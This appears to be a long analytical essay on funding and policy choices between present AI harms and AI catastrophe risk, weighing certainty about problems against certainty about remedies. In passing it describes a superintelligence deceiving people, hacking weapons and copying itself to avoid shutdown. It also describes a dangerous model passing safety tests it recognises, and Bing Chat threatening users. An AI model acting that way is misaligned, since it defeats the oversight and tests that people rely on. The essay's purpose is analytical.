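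These are selected texts, so they cannot show how often critics confuse the two kinds of certainty. Most date from 2023 or early 2024, and several of the writers are academics who are used to defending their premises. Much of the criticism appears in interviews and on social media, where people have less room to explain themselves, and critics may confuse the two more often there.

### What the replies dispute

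Defenders of AI catastrophe work have published several replies to these critics or similar ones. Most of the replies discussed here argue about the size, probability or timing of a catastrophe, and none accuses the critics of mistaking evidence of harm for evidence of a remedy.

One technologist replied to Lazar and colleagues within days, arguing that society can recover from inequality but not from extinction, and that many experts expect dangerous AI within a few decades. The technologist rejected the suggestion that worried companies should simply shut down, on the grounds that a less careful rival would take the lead, but did not challenge the claim that we can mitigate present risks now. The technologist cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example of a good response but gave no evidence that a similar body could control AI, just as Lazar and colleagues had asserted their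 own remedy without supporting it.

Häggström makes a different complaint, that AI ethicists who dismiss catastrophe rarely explain why the arguments for it are wrong. The complaint is unfair to the Brookings commentary and to Richards and colleagues, who spend most of their essay explaining why they think extinction is unlikely. It applies better to Hanna and Bender.

Häggström also concedes more to the critics than he needs to. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, who calls the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and agrees that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving resources to more concrete issues. But that case would also depend on whether anyone could do something about those issues. He then says that if the danger is real, addressing it is critical and AI safety is essential, again without considering whether the work would succeed. He takes up that question later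 and admits that nobody has produced a convincing plan for aligning superintelligent AI.

A 2023 editorial in Nature contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about extinction with serious discussion of "actual risks". In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) accuses Nature's editors of ignoring the stakes. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that could wipe out humanity.

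We can use Price's rule to decide when a danger deserves attention, so it is a fair answer to someone who wants to stop discussing extinction, but we can't use it to choose which project to fund. Price recommends that one community work on both short-term and long-term risks, partly because good regulation has to deal with both. That may be sensible, but he does not argue that any particular regulation would work.

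In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan, who helped to prepare the extinction statement, also want people to discuss both present and future harms. They argue that the two share root causes. If so, one remedy might reduce both, much as Lazar and colleagues hope, but only if somebody can change those causes at a reasonable cost.

The most systematic reply does examine remedies, though mainly for catastrophe. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turn three popular objections into numbered premises and assess each one. One objection, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty, runs roughly as follows. AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as recklessness or poor regulation. We already have good reasons to reduce those failings, and doing so would also reduce the risk of extinction, so there is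 little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

That argument does not confuse the two, because it depends on a remedy with two benefits. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the remedy is strong enough. People may be unable to overcome their failings well enough, and finding out which failings matter most may require studying the extreme scenarios that we should neglect according to the argument.

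They also examine the "checkpoints" argument made by Richards and colleagues, who say that an AI that wanted to replace humanity would first need a fully automated economy or control of terrible weapons, so people would have several chances to intervene. If those later interventions are likely to work, there is less reason to spend money on prevention now.

Suppose there are four checkpoints, each with a 70% chance of stopping a dangerous system. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. But if the same weakness could defeat all four at once, the chance could be as high as 30%. Swoboda and colleagues give reasons to expect such a weakness. A superintelligence might deceive people, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. They have more hope of stopping developers from building one in the first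 place, but that requires people to recognise the danger and cooperate. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, and no leading laboratory joined. (Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for that institute.)

This exchange is more useful to a donor than most of the debate because both sides give reasons why an intervention would or wouldn't work. Neither side asks whether interventions against biased hiring or wrongful arrests would work.

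Agreeing on how likely and how large each risk is would help settle the argument between the two camps, but it wouldn't be enough. Two donors could agree that hiring bias is certain and that the chance of extinction is 3%, and still fund different work because one trusts audits and the other trusts alignment research. Ordinary corporate risk assessments allow for this by recording how much better each risk could be controlled, as well as how likely and how serious it is.

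### A separate claim about distraction

Critics also say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, which could be true even if no remedy for those harms worked. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, while a control group read none. Reading the items raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, those who read the items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

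The experiments measured what individuals thought after reading headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they don't settle whether catastrophe talk affects funding or what regulators focus on. Buolamwini and Richards et al. worry most about those effects.

### Is the charge fair to opinion pieces?

Most of these critics were writing for a general audience, and no opinion piece can defend every premise. Lazar and colleagues had to answer a statement that day in under 1,000 words. Buolamwini's piece is an excerpt from a book, and Raji's remark is one sentence that a journalist selected. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstructions may miss some of the critics' more careful views. Anyone who reads the one-sentence extinction statement generously would be inconsistent to read the replies to it literally.

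Richards and colleagues had several thousand words, and they used some of them to discuss Pascal's wager and a mass extinction that plants may have caused in the Devonian period. They could also have included a paragraph on whether any of the proposed solutions had worked.

It also matters whether a critic could have supplied the missing evidence if an editor had asked. Buolamwini and Raji could have done so for facial analysis, because they had published their re-test four years earlier. The evidence on hiring audits or the hospital software would have been weaker, because nobody has shown that those remedies made hiring fairer or patients healthier. The claim "We can mitigate these risks now" was therefore well supported for some errors in facial analysis but had little support for many of the other harms the critics listed.

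A missing premise also matters more when a critic asks for money. Readers of an opinion piece can treat "let's focus on present harms" as an invitation to look into the subject. But a foundation deciding whether to give $1 million to an auditing project or an alignment laboratory needs to know what each would achieve, and it would have to look beyond these eight texts to find out.

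## Can certainty justify a priority apart from expected benefit?

Even if the foundation with $1 million found out what both projects would achieve, and the alignment laboratory had the higher expected value, the trustees might still choose the auditing project. They might want to be confident that their money helps somebody, distrust probabilities that nobody has measured, think that people already wronged by software have a special claim, or refuse to bet on a tiny chance of an enormous gain. All four reasons give weight to certainty, but only the claim of people already wronged depends mainly on being certain that a harm is real.

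### Being sure of making a difference

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* begins with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option has the higher expected value (12 lives versus 9.9), but it will almost certainly save nobody, and some people would reject it for that reason. *Difference-making risk aversion* is a willingness to give up some expected value for a better chance that your own action does some good.

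Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, suggest that caution about their own contribution explains why many donors prefer global health to preventing extinction, even when they accept that preventing extinction has the higher expected value. This differs from caution about how the world turns out. Someone who mainly wants the world to avoid its worst outcomes might well pay to make extinction less likely, much as a homeowner pays for fire insurance.

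Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to show that the two kinds of caution can conflict. In this version of their example, the numbers are how many people survive an outbreak in a village, and the coin stands for anything the donor can't foresee.

| Option | Survivors if heads | Survivors if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Steady remedy | 20 | 10 |
| Risky remedy | 10 | 21 |

The steady remedy saves 10 people whether the coin lands heads or tails. The risky one saves nobody on heads and 21 people on tails, so a donor who hates the idea of achieving nothing will choose the steady remedy. But without help, 10 villagers would survive on heads and none on tails. The steady remedy therefore gives equal chances of 10 or 20 survivors, while the risky remedy gives equal chances of 10 or 21. A donor who cared only about the villagers would choose the risky remedy.

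Donors who share this attitude can also achieve less as a group. Suppose two donors can each either fund a safe project that does the equivalent of saving 1.9 lives or back one of two rival remedies. Exactly one of the remedies will work, and it will save four lives. If both donors choose the safe project, they do the equivalent of saving 3.8 lives. If each backs a different remedy, together they are certain to save four lives, but each has a 50% chance of saving nobody. Greaves and colleagues suspect that people who play safe in such cases want their own lives to be meaningful. They don't call this motive immoral, but they distinguish it from pure concern for others.

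The best defence of these donors is practical. A donor can often estimate what her money will do but has little idea how the rest of the world will turn out, so avoiding probable failures may be a sensible rule of thumb. The coin example also depends on the risky remedy succeeding exactly when things would otherwise go badly, which isn't true of many real choices.

Even if we accept the preference, it is a preference for actions that are likely to help, which depends only partly on how certain the problem is. In the earlier comparison, work on problem A had only a 10% chance of success because its remedy was doubtful. Work on problem B had a 25% chance of doing the same amount of good, even allowing for the possibility that B was not real. A donor anxious to make a difference should therefore choose B.

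Rethink Priorities modelled a real-world campaign for road-safety laws in developing countries. Road deaths are a certain problem, but the campaign was a doubtful remedy, with only about a 24% chance of succeeding. Its expected value was roughly the same as that of a charity that distributes bed nets. A low to moderate level of difference-making risk aversion cut the campaign's value relative to the charity's by at least half.

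Projects to prevent extinction fared worse. Suppose someone would give up saving 10 people for certain only for at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000, even though a 1% chance has the same expected value. Under one of the models, that person would fund none of the extinction projects. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that many of the inputs were guesses. But anyone who rejects AI catastrophe work because of this kind of risk aversion should also hesitate over campaigns for new hiring laws, especially since New York City passed one and then barely enforced it.

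### Unknown probabilities

In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but nobody tells you how many there are of each. You win $100 if you draw a ball of a particular colour. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they need. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify that, because fewer than half of its balls would have to be red and fewer than half black. This preference for known probabilities over unknown ones is called *ambiguity aversion*.

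Greaves and colleagues describe a model in which a person considers a range of probabilities and takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected values in that range. If someone puts the chance of drawing red from the second urn between 40% and 60%, the bet's expected value is between $40 and $60. If she gives the lower figure three-quarters of the weight, the bet is worth $45 to her, compared with $50 for the first urn.

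A donor like this has a reason to avoid AI catastrophe work, because any figure for its chance of success is largely guesswork. Greaves and colleagues contrast this work with near-term work backed by good evidence, but they limit the contrast to "carefully selected" interventions. Bed nets fit that description, but many remedies for documented AI harms do not.

Suppose that biased hiring software certainly does 1,000 units of harm, and that two remedies would each remove 20% of it if they worked. Based on trials, the first has a 30% chance of working, so its expected benefit is 60 units. The second is an untested audit law with a chance of working somewhere between 5% and 75%, so its expected benefit is between 10 and 150 units. A donor who takes the midpoint, 80 units, will choose the law. A donor who gives the lower figure three-quarters of the weight and the higher figure one-quarter will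 value the law at 45 units and choose the tested remedy. More evidence that hiring software discriminates would not change the second donor's choice, because she was already certain that it does.

AI catastrophe work is still at a disadvantage here, because neither the problem nor the remedy has a known probability. If the danger has a 1% to 20% chance of being real, and a remedy has a 5% to 75% chance of working against it, the chance of both is between 0.05% and 15%. The top of that range is 300 times the bottom, compared with 15 times for the audit law. So certainty about a problem helps to satisfy an ambiguity-averse donor, but it does not reduce the doubt about the remedy.

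Ambiguity aversion counts against some work on extinction more than other work. Greaves and colleagues note that evidence constrains estimates for asteroid defence much better than estimates for AI. At higher levels of ambiguity aversion, Rethink Priorities' models rated the riskier extinction projects worse than doing nothing. Projects with a good chance of having an effect and little chance of backfiring still rated well.

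One objection to ambiguity aversion is that it can make a group of donors do worse by everyone's standards. Suppose one donor bets on red and another on black, and a single draw from each urn settles both bets. A winning bet on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a winning bet on the unknown urn saves 10.5. If both donors choose the unknown urn, one of them must win, so together they are certain to save 10.5 lives. If they are averse enough to ambiguity, they both choose the known urn and save only 10.

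Greaves and colleagues also point out that the chance of extinction is already highly uncertain, and that trying to reduce it need not make the world's prospects more uncertain. If a donor has already shrunk a poorly supported estimate towards a prior, marking it down again for ambiguity would penalise the same weakness twice. The best reply is that shrinkage needs a prior, and nobody agrees on one for AI catastrophe. It might be more honest for a donor who can't defend any single prior to work with a range.

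### What do developers, governments and funders owe?

A driver who damages a neighbour's car owes the neighbour a repair, even if the money would do more good as a donation to a malaria charity. Likewise, someone who harms people with an AI system has a duty to stop and to provide some redress, even if the same resources would do more good elsewhere. The Dutch government, for instance, had a duty to compensate the parents it had falsely accused of fraud, whatever else the money could have bought. Much of the appeal of AlgorithmWatch's objection to expected-value reasoning comes from cases like this.

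Certainty about the problem matters in itself here, because the duty exists only if the harm does. That certainty also has to meet a threshold, rather than being multiplied by the benefit. In many countries, a civil court awards full damages if a claim is more likely than not to be true and nothing if it isn't. An investigation that raises the chance that a company wronged a particular applicant from 40% to 60% would raise the expected value of helping her by only half, but it could allow a claim to succeed that would otherwise have failed.

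This gives Hanna and Bender's call for more scholarship on AI's harms a better justification than they offered. Good documentation can establish who owes what to whom, even if it doesn't show how to prevent the next case.

Redress may also need less evidence about remedies than prevention does. Compensation does not need a trial to show that it works, as long as the money reaches the right people. Ending a harm is harder, since an employer that tells a language model not to discriminate has not met its duty if the model still discriminates, and withdrawing a system can return people to an older process with its own biases. The duty determines who must act and for whose benefit, but the choice of action still depends on what works.

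Duties of this kind also apply to harms that have not happened yet. Someone who tests faulty brakes on a crowded street wrongs the bystanders even if nobody gets hurt. If AI developers are exposing everyone to a serious risk of catastrophe, they owe people precautions for the same reason, whether or not precautions are the best use of their money. People's claim to these precautions is weaker than the Dutch parents' claim in one respect, because experts disagree about how large the risk is.

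Governments have wider duties than developers because they have to protect people's rights against others as well as respect those rights themselves. New York City is responsible for enforcing its law on hiring tools, even though it did not write or use the tools. An outside foundation did not build the software, use it or undertake to regulate it, so it owes the victims no redress, although it might if its money came from the company responsible. It has at most a general duty to help people, and a family at risk of malaria can appeal to that duty just as well as a rejected job applicant can.

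A foundation could still choose to help victims collect what others owe them. Suppose that $100,000 in legal fees would give a group of applicants a 20% chance of winning $2 million. The expected compensation is $400,000, four times the cost, and the company that caused the harm would pay it. That could be an excellent grant. But if the chance were 2%, the expected compensation would be only $40,000, so the foundation needs evidence about how likely the remedy is to work.

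Some donors may feel that justice or compassion calls them to help present victims first, even without a strict duty to do so. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, which answers a paper by Unruh that focuses on what duty requires, gives the best reply. It argues that a good person aims to do more than duty requires, and that doing more good is better than doing less, all else equal. This argument is strong for a foundation with no special obligations. It is weaker for a developer or government that has wronged someone, because all else is not equal when the victim already has a claim on the money. Even so, a government could justifiably delay compensation to deal with an emergency that threatened millions of lives, provided it had good reason to think its response would help.

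### Tiny chances of enormous gains

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving 10 years, and then keeps offering further swaps. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by just 0.1%, so each looks worthwhile. After 50,000 swaps, the chance that the ticket works is less than one in a billion trillion, and the person dies that night.

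Many people worry that the enormous stakes of AI catastrophe work distract donors from its negligible chance of success. But rejecting such bets also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a theory that rejects them must either sometimes favor turning down an arbitrarily larger payoff to avoid a tiny drop in probability, or deny that if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third.

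Supporters of AI catastrophe work often reply that their probabilities aren't tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people in AI safety, when asked about the chance of human extinction within a decade, gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. These answers came from informal conversations, but even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is far higher than the devil's odds.

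*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* explains why this reply fails. In its example, God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't influence the coin. The relevant probability is the chance that your action changes the outcome. Someone who defends a grant just by saying that catastrophe is likely has therefore confused certainty about the problem with certainty about the remedy.

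An EA Forum summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, estimates how much spending on AI safety could reduce the risk of extinction. Kosonen considers the estimate conservative. It assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next 100 years and that $1 billion of safety work would remove 1% of that risk. The spending would then lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If every dollar contributes equally, smaller sums would lower it proportionally less.

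| Amount | Reduction in the chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

People who would ignore tiny probabilities disagree about the threshold. In the eighteenth century, Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, and Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* argues that nobody should dismiss a chance of one in a million or more, because airlines and engineers routinely guard against risks that small. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, but pilots still train for it. Kosonen's $1 billion programme would meet that threshold and Condorcet's but not Buffon's, while a $10,000 donation would meet none of the three.

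Kosonen thinks it is a mistake to judge each contribution separately. If an asteroid were approaching and the world had 100,000 cheap defences, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it, launching all of them would work more than 99% of the time. But if every operator followed Buffon's rule, nobody would launch any. The size of a probability also depends on how we divide up the action. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* estimates that crossing a road once without looking adds perhaps 8 in a million to your chance of injury. Someone who did it 25,000 times would have about an 18% chance of getting hurt.

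A reader of the summary asks why the collective chance should matter to a person who can't control what others do. That is a good question for an individual donor, and Kosonen's answer may not satisfy someone who judges each act only by its own consequences. A government or large foundation can avoid the problem because it decides on the whole programme.

The objection to acting on tiny probabilities would also apply to ordinary politics, and would rule out much of the work on documented harms. In an election with 100 million voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Someone who gives $50 to a campaign for a national law on hiring software may have a similarly small chance of changing the outcome.

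A better test may be whether there is evidence for the probability. In a comment on *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, one reader argues that we can trust even a one-in-a-trillion chance if it comes from a well-supported model, such as a statistical model of asteroid impacts. It is harder to trust an estimate that could be wrong by many factors of ten. For example, Greaves and colleagues' imaginary donor has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing extinction with $1,000, while Kosonen's assumptions would make it one in 100 billion, 10 trillion times higher. The objection is therefore strongest against a supporter who makes up a small chance of success and relies on the size of the stakes to make the expected benefit large.

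Claiming that the risk of extinction is high can also weaken the case for reducing it, as the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward*. In a simple version of the argument, humanity faces the same risk of extinction every century. If that risk is 1%, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds a century to humanity's future on average. If it is 20%, the same cut adds only five years, because a later catastrophe would probably end humanity before long. The usual reply is that the danger from AI could be concentrated in the next few decades, after which humanity might be safe for a very long time.

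The earlier comparison with bed nets avoids this dispute because it counts only people alive today. On Kosonen's assumptions, $1 billion spent on AI safety would save 80,000 of them in expectation, compared with 200,000 for nets. If the risk were 3%, the AI experts' median estimate, instead of 0.1%, the AI safety figure would rise to 2.4 million. Both AI safety figures assume that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk, which nobody has been able to test.

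## When is it right to act on a remedy that has not been proved?

Most remedies for documented AI harms, like AI safety work, have never had a proper trial. Uncertainty about whether a remedy works doesn't always mean that a donor or government should do nothing. They may be able to pay for better evidence first, or try the remedy for a while and stop if it fails, and sometimes it makes sense to go ahead despite the risk that it won't work.

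### What is a trial worth?

Suppose a remedy costs 10 units, does 20 units of good if it works and has a 30% chance of working. Adopting it at once has an expected value of −4 (0.3 × 20 − 10), which is worse than doing nothing. Now suppose a trial costing 1 unit would show for certain whether the remedy works. We would then adopt it only if it works, for a gain of 10 before subtracting the cost of the trial, so testing first has an expected value of +2 (0.3 × 10 − 1).

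The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, less the cost of learning it. Here the best choice without a trial is to do nothing, so the gain is 3 units before subtracting the trial's cost and 2 units after. Health economists call the gain before costs the expected value of perfect information. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* explains that it is an upper limit on what research is worth. A trial costing 4 units would therefore be a waste, even though it would settle the question.

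| Chance that the remedy works | Adopt at once | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −9 | −0.5 | Do nothing |
| 30% | −4 | +2 | Test |
| 60% | +2 | +5 | Test |
| 95% | +9 | +8.5 | Adopt |

With these costs, a trial is worthwhile only if the remedy has between a 10% and a 90% chance of working. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a similar rule for new technology, which is to adopt it above an upper threshold, reject it below a lower one and gather information in between. The thresholds move closer together as the cost of testing rises. If the trial cost 4 units, it would be worth running only if the remedy's chance of working were between 40% and 60%.

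The same method can show whether to study the problem or the remedy. Suppose the 30% comes from a 90% chance that the problem is real and a one-in-three chance that the remedy works if it is. Proving the problem is real would raise the overall chance only to 33%, and we still wouldn't adopt the remedy, so the proof would be worth nothing to this decision. Finding out whether the remedy works would be worth about 2.7 units, because a good result would raise the overall chance to 90%. If we swapped the two probabilities, only research on the problem would be worth paying for.

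Economists have made such calculations for real programmes. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* examines U@Uni, which encourages new university students to live more healthily. If the decision was whether to develop the programme and offer it to students, more evidence was worth at most £39 per person, or £18.3 million across everyone starting university in Britain in one year. If the decision was only whether to offer it, the limit was £1.71 per person. The unknowns that mattered most were how much the programme increased exercise and how many non-smokers would take up smoking without it.

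Few trials are decisive. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the value of perfect information from the value of a particular set of data, which is usually lower. Suppose that our trial approves 80% of remedies that work and 10% of those that don't. Testing first is then worth +0.7 instead of +2. If the trial approved 40% of useless remedies, a remedy that passed would have only a 46% chance of working. We need at least 50% to justify adopting it, so we would reject the remedy whatever the result, and the trial would not be worth running even if it were free. Safety tests may have this weakness if an AI model can recognise them, because a dangerous model could then pass too.

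### When does waiting cost too much?

The example so far assumes that the trial takes no time. Now suppose that it does take time, and that the remedy has a 60% chance of working. If it works, it does 2 units of good a year for ten years, when the harm would end anyway. Each year that testing delays the remedy then loses 2 units of good if the remedy works.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt at once | +2 |
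| Decisive trial lasting one year | +3.8 |
| Decisive trial lasting three years | +1.4 |
| One-year trial that approves 80% of good remedies and 10% of useless ones | +2.4 |

The delay caused by the three-year trial outweighs the value of the information it provides. The one-year trial is less accurate, but it is a better choice than either the three-year trial or adopting the remedy at once. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* similarly concludes that, when testing chemicals for toxicity, getting results quickly adds a lot to a test's value, even if the quick test leaves more doubt.

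Waiting does less damage if people can repair the harm later. An employer can repay workers its software underpaid, but nobody can compensate people who have died. If victims could recover half of what they lost during the three-year trial, the trial would be worth +3.2 and we should run it after all.

It also matters whether we can undo the remedy. If the original remedy, with its 30% chance of working, costs 1 unit a year and can be cancelled at any time, we can adopt it, spend 1 unit on monitoring, and cancel after a year if it hasn't worked. That plan is worth +1.3, while committing to the remedy for ten years would be worth −4. Health economists call this "approval with research". The alternative, "only in research", means withholding a decision until the data are in. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* recommends considering "only in research" when a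 treatment has large costs that nobody can recover, or when doctors would find it hard to switch back. Patients may get a worse treatment while the decision is withheld.

We learn from trying a remedy only if we can see its effects in time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals can discover such a failure because sepsis is common, but a measure against a once-in-a-century catastrophe could be useless for decades without anybody noticing.

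Finally, waiting may remove the chance to act. Suppose the remedy has a 60% chance of working and there is a 50% chance of losing the opportunity during a delay that does no other harm. Testing first is then worth +2, the same as adopting at once. If the risk of losing the opportunity is any greater, adopting at once is better. But if the remedy has only a 30% chance of working, adoption is still worth −4, however urgent the problem. Adoption would be worthwhile at that same 30% chance if the remedy did 200 units of good. Adopting at once would then be worth +50, while testing first, with the same 50% risk of losing the opportunity, would be worth only +27.5.

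### The evidence dilemma

Governments face these trade-offs with AI, in what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

Evidence about AI accumulates slowly because developers keep much of what they know private, test performance is a poor predictor of what happens in use, and the technology changes while researchers study it. During 2025, for instance, the length of coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of a programmer's time to about half an hour. A two-year study of a safeguard may therefore describe systems that few people still use.

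The dilemma applies to doubt about remedies as well as risks. It is hardest to escape when officials can neither obtain useful evidence nor adopt a measure they could later withdraw.

The case for acting on an unproved remedy is unusually clear when a developer plans to publish an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once people have downloaded them, the developer can't recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards. A government can repeal a rule requiring tests before publication, so delaying a safe model by mistake is easier to correct than releasing a dangerous one. Delay also has drawbacks, because researchers and small companies benefit from open models. A developer can reduce them by releasing a model to progressively larger groups and watching for problems, provided it keeps the weights private until the end.

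### Should regulation wait for evidence?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that if a government demands too much evidence before acting, it may never get that evidence.

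Companies choose what to disclose, so evidence of a problem may never become public. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, which helped make engineers complacent about safety warnings. Casper and colleagues also describe how tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation.

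The danger proved real in all of these examples. To judge how often early action is worthwhile, we would also need to count false alarms. The tobacco case is mainly about certainty about the problem, since the industry denied that smoking was dangerous. It is a good reason not to demand perfect proof of a harm, but a weaker reason to adopt an untested remedy.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with AI, while *process* regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules now, because those rules produce information. They list 15 goals, including registering the most advanced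 models, assessing their risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union fully met nine of the 15 in February 2025, and the United States met one.

Casper and colleagues expect two objections. The first is that the rules would burden developers, and they reply that leading companies had already promised to do much of the work. The second is that the information would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that evidence is meant to inform policy in this way.

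Both replies are reasonable, but process rules are remedies too, and they can fail. Suppose a reporting rule costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of revealing something that leads a government to prevent 20 units of harm. Its expected value is +1 unit. If nobody reads the reports or has the power to act on them, its value is −1. New York City's law on hiring tools was a process rule, and it produced little reliable information because enforcement was weak.

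Casper and colleagues mainly criticize a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others argued that governments should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues call the article's proposed milestones unworkably vague and point out that five of the 17 had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a fair reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. A policy does need more evidence if it is hard to reverse.

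The two sides agree more than their dispute suggests. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since made their own specific proposals for producing evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about safety, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Some also favour if-then rules, under which a government decides in advance how it will respond to a particular finding. People can agree on such rules even if they disagree about whether the danger will appear.

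If-then rules work only if the warning arrives before the harm. That leaves disagreement about strict limits on AI in cases where nobody could observe the benefits of the limits until it was too late. More research might never settle whether such limits work, so a government would have to act on its best estimate of their benefits and drawbacks.

### Remedies that help on several views

A government can rely less on uncertain forecasts by choosing a remedy that helps whichever forecast is right. Suppose officials disagree about whether AI will make biological attacks much easier. A safeguard inside AI models would do 30 units of good if AI does make them much easier and none if it doesn't. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that companies don't sell dangerous sequences, would do 12 units of good in the first case and 10 in the second, because attackers may not need AI. Each measure costs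 5 units.

If the chance that AI makes attacks easier is 20%, the safeguard is worth +1 and screening is worth +5.4. The safeguard is worth more than screening only if the chance is above about 36%. Screening has a positive net value at any probability, so officials who disagree about AI could all support it. But these figures hold only if both measures work as intended. When a remedy helps on several views of the problem, officials can be less certain about the problem before acting, but they need to be just as certain that the remedy works.

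This is the main attraction of *societal resilience*, a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) made an early case for it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect powerful models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to rely on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They favour a broad set of defences, with resilience, "the most neglected component today", at the centre. (They made the case while launching STABL, a research organisation that will study resilience, so they have a stake in the idea.)

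Other researchers have also turned towards resilience. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, added it as a fourth area of research because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) calls resilience measures "highly tractable", in contrast to slowing AI, which is politically contentious, and alignment, which is technically uncertain.

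The failure of prevention is a reason to want resilience as a second line of defence, but it isn't evidence that resilience works or of how much harm it would prevent.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Their examples come mostly from dangers that don't involve AI, and how well that experience transfers to AI probably depends on the measure. Offline backups can restore a hospital's records whether a person or an AI agent attacked them. Detectors for AI-generated images are still immature and have to keep up with the programs that make the images. Some defences, such as tools that find software flaws, could also help attackers.

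Measuring resilience is a start. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose indicators of how vulnerable a country is and how well it could cope and adapt. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts the approach to companies and warns against letting resilience become "an empty buzzword". A good score would show that a country had prepared, but to learn whether the preparation helped, researchers would have to check whether countries with better scores suffer less from similar incidents.

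Some measures are easier to test. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. If a power grid can't run without AI, shutting down a dangerous system could itself cause a disaster. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* therefore recommends preparing for the damage an emergency shutdown would do. A grid operator could rehearse by running part of its network without AI for a day and recording what fails. The drill would show whether switching off the AI was still a realistic option, though not whether society could survive a catastrophe.

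### Questions for any proposal

The same questions apply to a present harm and a catastrophic risk. The present harm is "nudification", in which software turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The proposed remedy is to make developers filter the material they use to train image models, so that new models can't do this. The catastrophic risk is an AI-assisted biological attack that starts a pandemic, and the proposed remedy is compulsory screening of DNA orders.

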